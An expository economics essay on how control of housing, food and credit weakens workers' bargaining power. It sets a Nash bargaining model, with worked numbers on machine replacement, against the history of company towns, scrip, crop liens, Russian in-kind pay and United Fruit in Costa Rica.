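# Human bargaining power when automated systems control access to necessities

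## What decides how much a worker can bargain for?

In AI-run production, AI systems plan, assign and check the work, whether for human owners or for goals of their own. People would still do the residual labor, which is work that machines can't do, that they would do at a higher cost, or that laws or customers' preferences reserve for people. One such worker might be a technician who clears blocked cooling pipes at a largely automated plant. The producer that runs the plant also owns her flat, supplies its electricity and stocks the only food shop within reach. It pays her partly in money and partly in housing, meals and treatment at its clinic. If she refuses its terms, she risks losing her wage, home and meals.

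Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of what two parties gain by cooperating, and it depends heavily on what each would have if they failed to agree. The producer controls much of what the technician would have without an agreement, because it controls access to necessities, the things a person cannot go long without, such as food, housing, energy and medical care.

The nearest precedent is the company town, where one employer owns the housing and most of the shops and services. *The Company Town* (Boyd, 2003) describes American towns in which a single firm sold workers their goods, hired the police, collected the garbage and dispensed justice. These towns were most closely associated with coal, largely because a company that opened a mine far from any settlement had to house and supply its miners. In the early 1920s, a federal commission found that 65 to 80 percent of miners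 in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20 percent in most of the more settled Midwest.

The comparison has one large gap, because the coal towns are evidence only about employers who controlled homes and food while they still needed workers. A mine owner in 1920 could dismiss any one miner but could not mine coal without miners. An AI-run producer may be able to give the technician's job to a machine, and her replacement cost is what the producer would spend to do so.

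Several older terms describe how such employers paid. Payment in kind is pay in goods, housing or services instead of money. Under a truck system, the employer pays in goods, or in credit that only its own store accepts. The West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Company Stores* traces the American stores partly to a British truck system in which laborers worked for food, fuel and clothing. Scrip is the employer's own token, paper or credit. In West Virginia's coal towns, the company store accepted scrip at face value, but nearby independent stores often discounted it by 10 to 30 percent, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. Tied housing is a home that a worker may occupy only while working for its owner. Workers paid in meals or tied housing cannot save that pay to move away or to live on during a long strike.

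A shortage of other employers is a different problem, though the two often go together. Monopsony is a labor market in which one employer, or a few, can set pay because workers have few alternatives. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) measures an employer's power by how many workers leave after a pay cut. If a 10 percent cut drives away 20 percent of the workforce, the elasticity of labor supply to that firm is 2, about the median of the estimates the paper reviews. In the simplest model, an employer facing that elasticity pays two thirds of what an extra worker adds to revenue. That model assumes the employer can change only the wage, but the owner of a company town could also change rents and store prices. By this measure of power, tied housing can itself create monopsony, because a worker who would lose her flat by quitting is less likely to quit over a pay cut,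 even if there are other employers nearby.

### The bargaining formula

Game theory offers a way to put these weaknesses into numbers. A party's fallback is what it has if the two sides reach no agreement; game theorists call it the disagreement point. In the model of wage bargaining that economists use most widely, which goes back to John Nash's work of 1950, each side gets the value of its fallback and the two divide the rest:

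pay = worker's fallback + b × (joint output − worker's fallback − employer's fallback)

The expression in parentheses is the gain from cooperating, and b, a number between 0 and 1, is the worker's share of it. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula but drops the employer's fallback, which standard hiring models set to zero. The technician's formula must include the fallback because machines affect her pay through it.

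Suppose she and the producer together make 100, and b is one half. She owns her home and has savings, so she would have 60 without a deal. The producer has nobody else to clear the pipes, so it would have nothing. Cooperating therefore gains them 40, and she gets half of that on top of her 60, so her pay is 80.

If the producer owns the flat and the shop, the worker loses access to both in a quarrel. Her fallback drops to 20, the gain from agreeing grows to 80, and her pay falls to 60, although the work and the output are unchanged. If the producer also has a machine that would leave it with 70 should she refuse, the gain shrinks to 10 and her pay falls to 25.

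In the final case, the producer still has the machine, but the worker has her house and savings back. Without a deal, she has 60 and the producer has 70. Together, that is more than the 100 they could make by working together, so they don't make a deal. The machine does the job and she keeps her 60, more than twice what the job paid when the producer controlled her home.

| Situation | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Pay if b = 1/2 | Pay if b = 1/10 |
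|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own home and savings, no machine | 60 | 0 | 80 | 64 |
| Producer controls home and food, no machine | 20 | 0 | 60 | 28 |
| Producer controls home and food, machine available | 20 | 70 | 25 | 21 |
| Own home and savings, machine available | 60 | 70 | no deal; worker keeps 60 | no deal; worker keeps 60 |

Control of necessities therefore weakens a worker's bargaining position by lowering her fallback, while a machine that can replace her weakens it by raising the employer's. Either can happen without the other, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. If the technician owned her home, her fallback would return to 60, but she would still be out of a job. Banning the machine would secure her job, but she would earn 60 instead of 80 for as long as the producer owned her flat.

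Replacement cost also sets a ceiling. A machine that leaves the producer with 70 out of 100 costs it 30, and the producer will not pay a person more than that for the same work. Economists who model pay under advanced AI arrive at a similar ceiling. The technician's fallback of 20 is the floor, since she would refuse anything less. Bargaining skill can only move her pay between 20 and 30. The formula does not tie the floor to what a worker had before the employer arrived. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes this point about people bargaining with AI.

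One half is a convenient value for b but probably too high. Jäger and colleagues collected studies of how much pay rises when a worker's own firm becomes more productive, and the average was about ten cents for each extra dollar, which implies a b of one tenth. The last column of the table uses that figure, and it changes which weakness matters more. With b at one half, the technician loses 20 when she loses control of her home and a further 35 when the machine arrives. With b at one tenth, the losses are 36 and 7. A worker who gets little of the gain from cooperating loses little when a machine arrives, and her living depends almost entirely on her fallback.

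Patience helps decide b. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models in which two sides take turns making offers and both dislike delay. When the offers follow each other quickly, each side's share of the gain is the other side's rate of impatience divided by the sum of the two rates. A worker nine times as impatient as her employer gets a tenth of the gain. Somebody with no savings and no food at home has good reason to be impatient, so control over food may well lower b as well as the fallback.

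### Fallbacks and outside options

The easiest mistake in using the formula is to enter the wrong kind of alternative. In a strike, Binmore and colleagues argue, the fallback is what each side lives on while the dispute lasts. An outside option is the best alternative a worker can reach by leaving, such as another employer, a plot of land or public support. It affects the bargain only if it is better than what the worker would get from the bargain anyway.

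The technician with a fallback of 20 and no machine involved bargains her way to pay of 60. If another plant offers her a job worth 50, her pay stays at 60, because she would be worse off taking that job and the producer knows it. If the offer is worth 70, the producer has to match it. Treating the offer of 50 as her new fallback would instead predict pay of 75. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the two predictions against each other and found that the one in which unattractive offers make no difference performed well. That prediction assumes that the other side always has a last chance to improve its offer before anyone leaves. If a party can walk out as soon as the other refuses its offer, the theory allows several outcomes, including some in which a "final offer" works as a threat.

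The same distinction applies to the machine. It is part of the producer's fallback if the producer can switch it on as soon as the technician stops work, and an outside option if the producer must first dismiss her for good and then install it. The distinction matters little for a good machine. One that leaves the producer with 70 lowers her pay to 25 as a fallback and to 30 as an outside option. It matters more for a mediocre machine that leaves the producer with 35. As a fallback, that machine would cut her pay from 60 to 42.5. As an outside option, it would leave her pay at 60, because the producer already keeps 40 by employing her.

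Economists have modeled the weaker kind of threat, a machine that nobody has yet installed. In *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), a firm with an unfilled job compares the cost of a robot with the benefit, then either automates the job or looks for a worker. The chance to automate later makes an unfilled job worth more to the firm. That value is the firm's fallback when it negotiates with an applicant, so wages stay lower even in jobs that people continue to do. The published version, Leduc and Liu (2024), keeps this mechanism, but direct evidence for it is limited. They cite a study by Arnoud, who found slower wage growth in American occupations that were easier to automate, though other differences between occupations could also explain this. Their model also fits American data noticeably better when firms automate unfilled jobs than when they automate filled ones, so it is a better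 guide to an applicant's bargaining position than to the technician's.

The formula does badly in a much sharper test on the worker's side. Jäger and colleagues studied four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers and not for others, in one case by up to 28 percent. Austrians who quit can draw these benefits after 28 days, so a higher benefit should have strengthened the bargaining position of anyone prepared to leave. With b at 0.1, the formula predicted that each extra dollar of benefit would add between 24 and 48 cents to pay. The measured effect was less than one cent, and the data rule out more than three. Even people hired straight out of unemployment did not get higher wages.

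One explanation they offer is that each side in a pay negotiation threatens to prolong it rather than end it, so benefits payable after leaving would matter little. That fits the theory of outside options, and it makes the company town look worse, because eviction during a strike takes away a necessity while the dispute is still going on. The Austrian reforms did not change what workers had to live on during a dispute, so they are not evidence that losing a home is harmless. They do give a reason to doubt that a modest public income would raise pay much for people who stay in their jobs, however much it helped those who left.

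### Exit and voice

Workers can use their leverage through exit or voice, terms that Freeman (1980), in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market*, took from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit at work mostly means quitting. Voice means telling the people in charge what has to change, and in the labor market Freeman identifies it with unions and collective bargaining. According to Boyd, the economic historian Price Fishback concluded that American coal miners protected themselves in both ways, by moving to better mines and by joining unions and striking.

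Exit depends on the worker's outside option, while voice acts mainly on the employer's fallback. In a company town without machines, the technician earns 60 only if nobody else can take her place. If a second technician with the same fallback of 20 would do the job for 60, the producer can get 40 without her, and her pay drops to 40. The second technician then has to compete with that wage, and they undercut each other until both work for 20. If they make their demands together and neither will replace the other, the producer's fallback returns to zero and their pay returns to 60.

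Workers need some protection for their complaints to be effective. In three large American surveys, Freeman found that union members left their jobs less often than other workers on the same pay. He attributed part of the difference to grievance procedures, which gave workers a way to settle complaints without quitting. Almost all major union contracts had such a procedure, compared with 30 percent of the nonunion firms in one survey. During the 1920s many companies set up their own employee representation plans without unions, but many of these failed because workers feared retaliation and had no power to affect decisions. Workers have more to fear when their employer is also their landlord, because it can threaten their housing as well as their jobs.

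A machine weakens workers' voice even when they stand together. In the company town without machines, the producer keeps 40 of the 100 and loses all 40 in a strike. Once the machine is available, the producer keeps 75 while the technician works and 70 while she strikes, so it loses 5 even if no one breaks the strike.

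## How did employers gain power by controlling housing, food and credit?

A century ago, coal operators could not replace striking miners with machines, but many owned the miners' houses and the only store within reach. They had built the houses and stores because the mines were remote, and many later added a school and a church. Coal companies also owned the land for miles around, so even a miner with money could not buy a plot there, and no rival store could open.

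According to Boyd, company towns housed 50 percent of miners in Pennsylvania and 25 percent in Ohio in the early 1920s, both well below the share in Southern Appalachia. Rents helped companies recover the cost of construction, as Singh notes in *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns* (2023). The better towns had electric light, a hospital and a cinema, and the president of one West Virginia coal company said his firm paid for these because it had to compete for labor. An owner who built a town to attract miners could still use it against them in a dispute.

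### Housing and eviction

Most of these miners lived in tied housing, and Boyd reports that the company could usually end a lease at five days' notice. Many leases barred anyone who did not work for the company from living in the house or coming onto the property. Some leases let the company enter the house and make rules for the roads leading to it. Owners sometimes turned away peddlers and deliveries from independent stores, and Singh adds that they often allowed no guests except workers' relatives. These rules kept out union organizers as well as competing shopkeepers. In Logan County, West Virginia, the coal operators' association paid the sheriff $32,700 a year for deputies, who collected the companies' rents and forced organizers out of the county.

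The strike on Paint Creek, near Charleston, West Virginia, shows how operators used these powers. The miners' union contract expired on April 1, 1912, and the operators did not renew it. The miners struck on April 18 after the operators refused them a raise, according to e-WV's *Paint Creek-Cabin Creek Strike*. In May the operators hired 300 guards from the Baldwin-Felts Detective Agency to protect company property and evict the strikers. The guards destroyed $40,000 worth of furniture and other belongings, according to the National Park Service's *Paint Creek and Cabin Creek Strikes*. They also kept strikers off the bridges and beat those who tried to board trains, while the operators brought in replacement workers from the South and New York.

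The United Mine Workers union put up a tent colony for evicted families at Holly Grove. On the night of February 7, 1913, a coal operator and the county sheriff took an armored train with its lights off through the colony and fired into the tents, killing a miner. The union and the coal operators did not sign a new contract until July, after months of martial law and 25 deaths.

Eviction made it harder for the strikers to hold out and easier for the operators. It freed houses for replacement workers, who had nowhere else to live in a valley that the companies owned. The union's tents partly offset the strikers' loss of housing, which helps explain how the strike could last more than a year.

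The senators who investigated the strike found no peonage, meaning forced labor to pay off a debt. But the Senate Committee on Education and Labor's *Investigation of Paint Creek Coal Fields of West Virginia* (1914) lists grievances about property among the causes of the conflict: miners had no chance to buy homes, only private roads led to the schools and stores, and operators shut out anyone they objected to.

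Eight years later, in Mingo County, operators evicted miners just for joining the union. Some 3,000 miners along the Kentucky border joined in 1920, and the companies dismissed them and forced hundreds from their homes, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. Operators then hired guards to clear a tent camp sheltering evicted families, though the guards had no legal authority to do so, according to the National Park Service's *Matewan Massacre*. In May, after Baldwin-Felts detectives had evicted several families in Matewan, a gunfight at the railroad station killed ten people.

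Forcible evictions had become dangerous, so the operators went to court. In the test case, the Wilhelmina Coal Company argued that a miner named B. H. Young was a servant whose house came with the job, not a tenant. The difference mattered because state law entitled tenants who paid weekly to a week's notice and those who paid monthly to a month's. Because the company deducted rent from Young's pay every two weeks, his lawyers argued that it owed him two weeks' notice. The judge directed the jury to find for the company, and the state's highest court declined to review the case. Hundreds of miners then left their houses. Even without a strike, a miner injured underground could lose both his wage and his home.

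### Rent at Pullman

The Pullman company, which built railroad cars, owned its workers' homes in a town on the edge of Chicago but did not run the stores there. When orders collapsed in the depression of 1893, it cut wages by an average of about 25 percent and left rents unchanged, according to the United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike*. *The Strike at Pullman*, by the company's president, Pullman, and its second vice-president, Wickes, puts the average cut for workshop employees at 19 percent.

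Because rent did not fall with wages, even the smaller cut reduced workers' income after rent by more than 19 percent. In the year before the slump, the average shop employee earned about $51 a month and the average company dwelling rented for $10, which would leave $41 for everything else. A 19 percent wage cut would reduce that to $31, a fall of 24 percent, and a 25 percent cut would reduce it to $28, a fall of 31 percent.

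Many workers also lost hours. One of them, Coombs, had little more than half-time work in the year to April 1894 and earned $345.68. His rent and water cost $15.71 a month, or 55 percent of those earnings over a full year. A pamphlet sympathetic to the strikers described a skilled man who worked twelve ten-hour days for $9.07 and paid $9 of it for half a month's rent. Pullman and Wickes identified him as a painter and replied that he had worked less than 44 hours. That correction means his hourly wage was much higher than the pamphlet claimed, but he still had only seven cents left after rent.

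The United States Strike Commission found that the company's rents were 20 to 25 percent higher than those for similar accommodation in Chicago and the surrounding towns, ignoring the company town's appearance and sanitation. The company defended its rents by pointing out that its houses were brick, had proper drains, and returned less than 4 percent a year on what they had cost. About two thirds of the employees lived in the town, including 1,135 lodgers. The company left out these lodgers when it said that fewer than a third of its shop employees were its tenants.

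Workers were free to rent elsewhere, but the commission concluded that fear kept them in Pullman while the company had empty homes there, because they expected it to favor its tenants when work was scarce. The company told those who asked for arbitration that wages and rents were separate matters, so its reasons for cutting pay did not apply to rents.

The Pullman company's workers struck in May 1894. The American Railway Union then boycotted trains that carried Pullman cars, until a federal court ordered it to stop and President Cleveland sent in the army (Teaching American History, *Report on the Chicago Strike*). By late August the company had 2,337 people on its shop rolls, 559 of them new.

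### Scrip and the company store

In the second half of November 1920, a miner at a large West Virginia coal company earned $107.50 and took home $7.25 in cash. The other $100.25 covered what he had spent and owed before payday.

A miner could usually draw scrip as soon as the company owed him wages. If he had earned $22 by the end of the first week, the company would issue him up to $22 in coupons or metal tokens and charge them to his account. He could spend them at the company store and, in some camps, at the company's poolroom or cinema. On payday he got a statement of his earnings, less his scrip, store purchases and charges for rent, electric light, coal, the company doctor, the hospital and tool sharpening. At the usual rates, the fixed charges were roughly $10 to $17 a month. The company's payroll did not itemize this miner's debts of $100.25, but most of that must have been for things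 other than the fixed charges, probably goods from the store.

Most of the 266 men on the same payroll kept more. They earned $79.31 on average and received two thirds of it in cash. Boyd cites Fishback's finding that most miners lost no more than 60 percent of their pay to scrip, and that companies seldom carried a debt for longer than two weeks. Companies commonly limited scrip to wages already earned, so scrip alone did not put a miner in debt, but with it he could more easily reach payday with nothing to save. One company's superintendent wrote that his theaters would be emptier if miners could not buy tickets with scrip, because they often had scrip when they had no money.

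By the 1920s most companies had stopped requiring miners to use the company store, but those that owned all the land and kept peddlers out hardly needed the rule. Control of the store also let an employer take back a raise. Samuel Montgomery, a West Virginia official who mediated a wartime pay settlement, said that the stores raised their prices two days later by exactly enough to cancel the raise. Montgomery sympathized with the miners, and a federal survey in 1922 found only modest price differences between company and independent stores, so his account is better evidence that companies could do this than that most of them did.

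The truck system relied more on compulsion and debt. Employers in Britain and the United States made workers buy at company stores, where many ran up debts so heavy that they found it hard to move, according to *Attaching Workers Through In-kind Payments* (Friebel and Guriev, 2005). A West Virginia miner in 1920 could shop elsewhere if he could find another store, and he settled his account every two weeks. But if he spent most of his pay at the company store, he was no better able to save for a strike or a move than a worker under the truck system.

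### Debt to the country store

Debt matters more to people who are paid once a year. After the Civil War, many farmers in the cotton states rented land or worked it for a share of the crop, and they had no income until the harvest. Banks were also scarce. In 1880 the cotton states had one for every 32,000 people, compared with one for every 6,000 outside the South, according to figures in *Credit Merchandising in the Postbellum American South* (Molinari, 2002). Farmers therefore bought food and supplies on credit from a country store and pledged their future crop as security, an arrangement called a crop lien.

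The store charged interest by setting one price for cash and a higher one for credit. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated in 1977 that the difference amounted to average interest of 60 percent a year. At that rate, food that cost $100 in cash would cost about $130 if bought on credit six months before the harvest. If the farmer's crop did not cover the bill, he carried the balance into the next year, and the lien tied him to the same merchant. Ransom and Sutch also argued that merchants would lend only to farmers who grew cotton. A farmer who planted more cotton had less land for food, so he had to buy more of it on credit.

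Ransom and Sutch attributed the high prices to distance. Stores were between 5.5 and 9 miles apart on average, too far for most farmers to compare prices, which gave each merchant what they called a territorial monopoly. Claudia Goldin and Peter Temin thought the 60 percent estimate was too high, and Peter Coclanis argued that the risk of default justified steep prices. Competition should also have brought prices down, because opening a store took little capital and Goldin found that the number of stores in the cotton states grew by 18.5 percent a year between 1870 and 1875.

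Molinari explains how prices could be high even though so many new stores opened. Only established merchants knew which of their customers repaid their debts. A merchant with unreliable customers could charge even more than a monopolist normally would to show rivals that the district was not worth entering. New stores would open in districts with better payers. The model is theoretical and shows only that high prices and many new stores could coexist.

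Researchers also disagree about whether debt trapped farmers from one year to the next. In *Debt peonage in postbellum Georgia*, Fishback found that debt left over after the harvest was not a major problem there in the 1880s. However, farmers who relied on bought supplies were more likely to be in debt, and more likely to rely on bought supplies later. Ransom and Sutch used records of 11,202 farms to reconsider their 1977 book, *One Kind of Freedom*. They concluded that 30 percent of farms in the cotton regions were locked in to cotton, and that another 16 percent were growing too much food to try to stay out of debt. The evidence that farmers depended on store credit during the growing season is therefore stronger than the evidence that they could never clear their debts.

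The lender was often also the landlord, as merchants acquired farms and some planters became merchants. A tenant who fell out with such a landlord could lose his land, his house and his supply of food at once. In the 1930s, landlords commonly charged tenants a flat 10 percent on advances that lasted about seven months, according to Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944). Because tenants drew the money monthly, they owed each installment for only about four months on average, which made the interest rate around 30 percent a year.

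### Payment in goods in Russia

Russian employers in the 1990s could hold workers in place without lending them anything, because workers paid in goods could not save enough to move. In one survey of firms, the share that replaced some wages with goods rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 27 percent by 1998. Workers received food, their own factory's products and in some cases manure. Friebel and Guriev estimate that moving from Ryazan to Moscow, less than 200 kilometers away, cost six months' to a year's Moscow wages, paid in advance.

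To explain why a rival employer would not simply attract these workers by offering cash, Friebel and Guriev model a region with a few employers and a distant city where pay may be better next year. A worker needs cash to move there, because lenders cannot trust someone with no collateral to repay them after arriving. This year, each worker and firm agree on payment in cash or in goods. If the city job appears, only the workers who were paid in cash leave.

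Each worker who stays makes it easier for local firms to fill their jobs next year. She knows what she is giving up, however, so a firm that pays in goods must offer her a package worth more than the cash wage. Her present employer bears that whole cost, but any firm in the region may be the one to hire her next year. A firm therefore pays in goods only if

(what one more local worker is worth to all employers) ÷ (number of employers) > what the worker loses if she cannot move

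Suppose an employed worker produces 100 and keeps half. She has an 80 percent chance of finding local work next year, so staying is worth 40. A city job would be worth 52 after the cost of moving, so she loses 12 if being paid in goods keeps her from leaving. One more worker in the region raises the number of filled jobs by 0.6 on average, and each filled job is worth 50 to its employer, so employers gain 30 in total if she stays. A single employer gains all 30, which is more than her loss of 12, so it pays in goods. Two employers gain 15 each, which is still more than 12, so they also pay in goods. Three employers gain only 10 each, so they pay cash.

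The example changes one assumption in the published model. Friebel and Guriev assume that the city job, after moving costs, is worth more than everything the worker produces locally, which here would mean more than 100. One extra worker can fill at most one job, so the gain to employers could never cover a loss that large, and no firm would pay in goods. Friebel and Guriev's argument works only with a smaller gap, like the one used here.

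In the model, workers who have jobs gain from payment in goods only if they have some bargaining power, which lets them share in the benefit to the firm. The unemployed and the self-employed lose, because people who would otherwise have moved away now compete with them for local jobs. The region as a whole gains only if it is short of workers.

Friebel and Guriev tested the model on surveys of Russian households in 38 communities in the winters of 1995–96 and 1996–97. They measured the concentration of employment as the share of local workers employed by the four largest employers. An increase of one standard deviation in this share, or 29 percentage points, cut the probability that a worker left the community by up to 3.6 percentage points. It also raised the probability that a worker was paid in kind by at least 3 percentage points.

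The first result is less certain than the second because the surveys did not follow people who moved. Friebel and Guriev had to count everyone interviewers could not find as having left, including people who had died or not responded, which put leavers at 17 percent of the sample. When they excluded people who had disappeared without having planned to move, the share of leavers fell to 4 percent and the effect to about 1 percentage point, which is still about a quarter of all departures. Payment in kind explained only part of the effect. Wages were lower where a few employers dominated, and workers there were still less likely to leave after Friebel and Guriev accounted for income, payment in kind and late wages.

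West Virginia's miners could move more easily. Singh reports that the economist William Boal found they changed employers fairly quickly when wages differed, partly because the railroads that served the mines also carried passengers. A miner with $7.25 could probably reach the next mine and hope to rent another company house there. Leaving the area took more money, and Boyd concluded from differences in incomes and food prices that miners moved within mining districts but not between them.

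## How much worse off were workers in company towns?

Economic historians disagree about how much workers lost by living in a town their employer owned. Fishback argues that mines had to compete for miners, and that this kept store prices, rents and wages close to those elsewhere. Boyd found that miners in districts full of company towns lived far worse than those in districts with few of them. Both draw on a 1922 survey by the United States Coal Commission.

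### Prices at the company store

Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, argues that when miners can choose between mines, mines compete on the whole package of pay, prices, rent and living conditions. If two mines pay the same wage but one charges more for groceries, miners will leave that mine until it cuts its prices or raises its wages. The paper's evidence on prices fits this argument. Company stores in nonunion areas generally charged about the same as independent stores nearby, and isolated mines with more expensive stores may have made up for it with higher wages.

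The Coal Commission's figures put the difference at 4.2 percent in southern West Virginia and 7 percent in Alabama. Fishback took 4.2 percent to be the most that a company store could charge for its convenient location. Food took about 45 percent of a miner's budget in southern West Virginia, so a miner who bought all his food at the company store lost

4.2 percent × 0.45 = 1.9 percent of his spending.

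The average man on the West Virginia payroll of November 1920 earned $79.31 in half a month. If he spent all of it, the premium cost him about $1.50. With the same food budget, an Alabama miner would have lost about 3.2 percent.

Comparing neighboring stores can understate how much extra miners paid, because an independent store whose only rival is the company store needs to charge only slightly less. The commission also compared prices in mining districts with those in the nearest city. Boyd reports that stores in the New River district charged about 9 percent more than stores in Charleston, and stores in the Kanawha district charged about 5 percent more. A 9 percent premium would cost a miner about 4 percent of his spending, though some of it presumably paid for hauling goods into the mountains. In other districts, prices were no higher than in the nearby city.

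Miners also bought supplies for their work. In 1913, Lawrence Lynch found that companies sold them black powder, the explosive used to break up coal, at an average markup of 62 percent. That markup is over cost, not over another shop's price, but few miners can have had another shop to buy explosives from. In the 1910 census, many mines reported that they lost money on coal and stayed in business by selling to their own employees.

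Fishback found that rents for company houses were in line with rents in independent towns, and that companies with exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 percent less, a difference of $2.70 per half month for the average man on the 1920 payroll. Boyd reads this as a sign that wages adjusted to differences between towns, as they would if miners could choose among them. But an employer with few rivals would also have reason to pay less where it provided more. The wage difference shows that miners paid for better sanitation through lower wages, but not whether the overall combination of wages, housing and sanitation was fair.

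British employers who ran truck systems also charged a premium in their stores. Tan (2006), in *Regulating Wages in Kind*, argues that this premium was the cost of credit, since employers advanced wages in cash and goods. Credit from independent lenders usually cost at least as much. Tan concludes that truck reduced wages by less than people believe, and that workers benefited from it. Employers also profited, because they bore no risk on these loans.

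Tan's comparison shows that workers had no cheaper lender, but not that the credit was cheap. In West Virginia, miners usually drew scrip against wages they had already earned. If the whole 4.2 percent premium were a charge for getting those wages a week early, it would equal simple interest of 218 percent a year. Weekly cash pay would have made most of this borrowing unnecessary.

### The gap with Illinois

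The Coal Commission declined to compare living conditions across districts because it said miners in different places differed "greatly in habits and ideals." Boyd did compare them, finding that nearly 90 percent of the food items priced in one district also appeared in the lists for others, and building a price index from them. Food was up to 15 percent cheaper in the districts where the fewest miners lived in company towns, such as Illinois and Ohio. Adjusted for these prices, incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70 percent higher.

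Most of that gap came from what miners earned, and store prices account for little of it. If food in Illinois cost the full 15 percent less, a real income 70 percent higher corresponds to a money income about 45 percent higher (1.70 × 0.85 = 1.445). Boyd had prices only for food, which took about 30 percent of a miner's budget around Illinois and 45 percent in southern West Virginia. If everything else cost the same in both places, cheaper food would raise the Illinois miner's advantage from 45 percent to between 51 and 55 percent.

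Unions probably explain some of the difference. The United Mine Workers had organized Illinois thoroughly, while much of southern West Virginia remained nonunion, partly because company towns made it easier for operators to keep unions out. A comparison that held union membership constant would therefore leave out part of the harm that company towns did.

The number of days worked is harder to account for, because a miner's income depends on both his daily pay and how many days the mine runs, and Boyd could not separate the two. The commission's wage records were unavailable, partly because a fire had burned some of its archives. Skill and seam thickness may also have differed, and miners on piece rates could load more coal from a thicker seam. Company towns therefore caused some part of the 70 percent, but Boyd's figures are not enough to determine how much.

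Boyd's dissertation, *The economics of the coal company town* (1993), also compared counties within West Virginia between 1901 and 1910. Miners in the southern counties earned less than those in the north, so wage differences could persist even within one small state. Trackmen, who were apparently boys and young men, earned less where fewer companies employed most of the workers, but miners did not. On this evidence, having few rival employers did not lower grown men's pay.

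### How far could a mine owner cut wages?

Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, reached a similar conclusion by using county records from West Virginia's nonunion mines between 1897 and 1932 to estimate how the supply of labor responded to wages. Boal and Ransom explain in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* that, by his estimates, a company that cut wages by 1 percent would lose at least 2 percent of its workers within the year and most of them in the long run. Workers left this readily even though 79 percent of the state's miners lived in company-owned houses in the early 1920s.

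How much an owner gains by underpaying depends on how far ahead he looks. Boal measured the gap between what an extra worker adds to revenue and what he is paid, as a percentage of the wage. For an owner who plans ahead, that gap is a weighted average:

gap = (1 − d) × (1 ÷ short-run elasticity) + d × (1 ÷ long-run elasticity)

Here d is the value today of a dollar of profit next year. If an owner cared only about this year, d would be zero, and with a short-run elasticity of 2, his gap would be 50 percent. If he discounts the future by 10 percent a year, d is 0.91. The first term is then 0.09 × 50 percent, or about 4.5 percent, and the second is close to zero because nearly all workers would eventually leave. Boal estimated that owners would push wages down by only about 5 percent.

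Boal's 5 percent figure measures how far one company could underpay its miners when others within reach paid more. A miner who can move easily among ten mines gains little if all ten pay badly, so the figure is compatible with a large pay gap between West Virginia and Illinois. It also covers only ordinary hiring and quitting, not what an operator could gain by evicting a whole camp during a strike.

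Michael Rubens found more employer power in Illinois in an earlier period. *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption* (Rubens 2024) estimates that mine owners' power over workers there grew during the 1890s. In a revised version, Rubens calculates that a further increase in this power of one standard deviation would have raised the use of mechanical coal cutters by 21 percent and reduced output by 21 percent. Stronger owners have more reason to buy machines because they can more easily resist workers' demands for a share of the savings. These figures depend more on the assumptions of an industry model than Boal's do, but they are a reason not to extend his finding to every coalfield and decade.

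### United Fruit in Costa Rica

The most detailed study of a company's effect on the people who lived on its land is *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020), which covers the United Fruit Company in Costa Rica. The American banana company operated there from 1899 to 1984 on a concession covering about 9 percent of the country. It was the only employer on the concession and required its workers to live on its plantations, where it ran the houses, shops, schools and hospitals. The study examines whether the people living there ended up poorer than their neighbors.

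The company chose its land for growing bananas, so comparing that land with the rest of the country would be misleading. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten therefore studied a stretch of the land's border whose placement was close to arbitrary. In 1904 the legislature settled a dispute over the concession by declaring some of the land state property, with the Reventazón River as the boundary. Expropriation was expensive, so the government assigned each existing plot that straddled the river entirely to one side, and the border follows the river only roughly. The law also barred anyone from selling land on the state's side back to the company. Few people had lived in the area before, and land within 5 kilometers of the border has much the same elevation, slope and temperature on both sides.

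The study uses census records for 8,786 households in 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011. It counts a household as poor if it falls short in at least one of four things: housing, sanitation, education or the capacity to earn enough for its members. In 1973, while the company was still operating, households on the company's side were 29 percent less likely to be poor. Over all four censuses, they were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor, a difference of 26 percent relative to the area's poverty rate of 48 percent. By 2011, the original gap had narrowed by 56 percent.

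Those figures come from the 2020 draft. *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022), which accompanies the published article, compares 13,850 households over a wider area, along every part of the border where the geography matches. Over all years, households on the company's side were 10.3 percentage points, or 23 percent, less likely to be poor. In 1973 the gap was 10.2 points, but 71 percent of households in this larger area were poor that year, so those on the company's side were only about 14 percent less likely to be poor. The gap had barely narrowed by 2011, when it was 9.5 points. The company's side was better off in both samples, but the figure of 29 percent depends on which stretch of border one uses.

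The company does not seem to have attracted people who would have prospered anyway. In 1927, migrants to districts where it held land were less likely to own property or to have attended school than migrants to other parts of Costa Rica. The company had not impoverished its neighbors either, since in 1973 they were much less likely to be poor than people in rural areas farther away. When Méndez and Van Patten moved the border 2 or 4 kilometers in either direction in their analysis, the difference between the two sides disappeared.

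Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten attribute the difference mainly to what the company built. By 1955 it had built 62 primary schools, and between 1947 and 1963 it spent on average 23 percent more per pupil than the government did. Its hospitals treated workers and their families in return for a compulsory 2 percent of pay. Between 1907 and 1917 they spent more than twice as much on each of these patients as on each outsider they treated. Because the company largely restricted its services to people who worked and lived on the plantations, families just across the border benefited little.

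The company had an obvious reason to keep workers healthy in malarial country. Its own reports suggest that it provided schools, churches and tennis courts to keep them from leaving. In 1923, the head of agriculture in one division estimated that a laborer stayed less than two months on average. Many left to pick coffee, which paid well during the harvest. The report for 1925 recommended gardens, schools and entertainment for married men's families, and concluded that managers must "take an interest in our people" to keep them. The company increased this spending in the mid-1920s, and by 1929 a farm superintendent reported that the old labor shortages had stopped.

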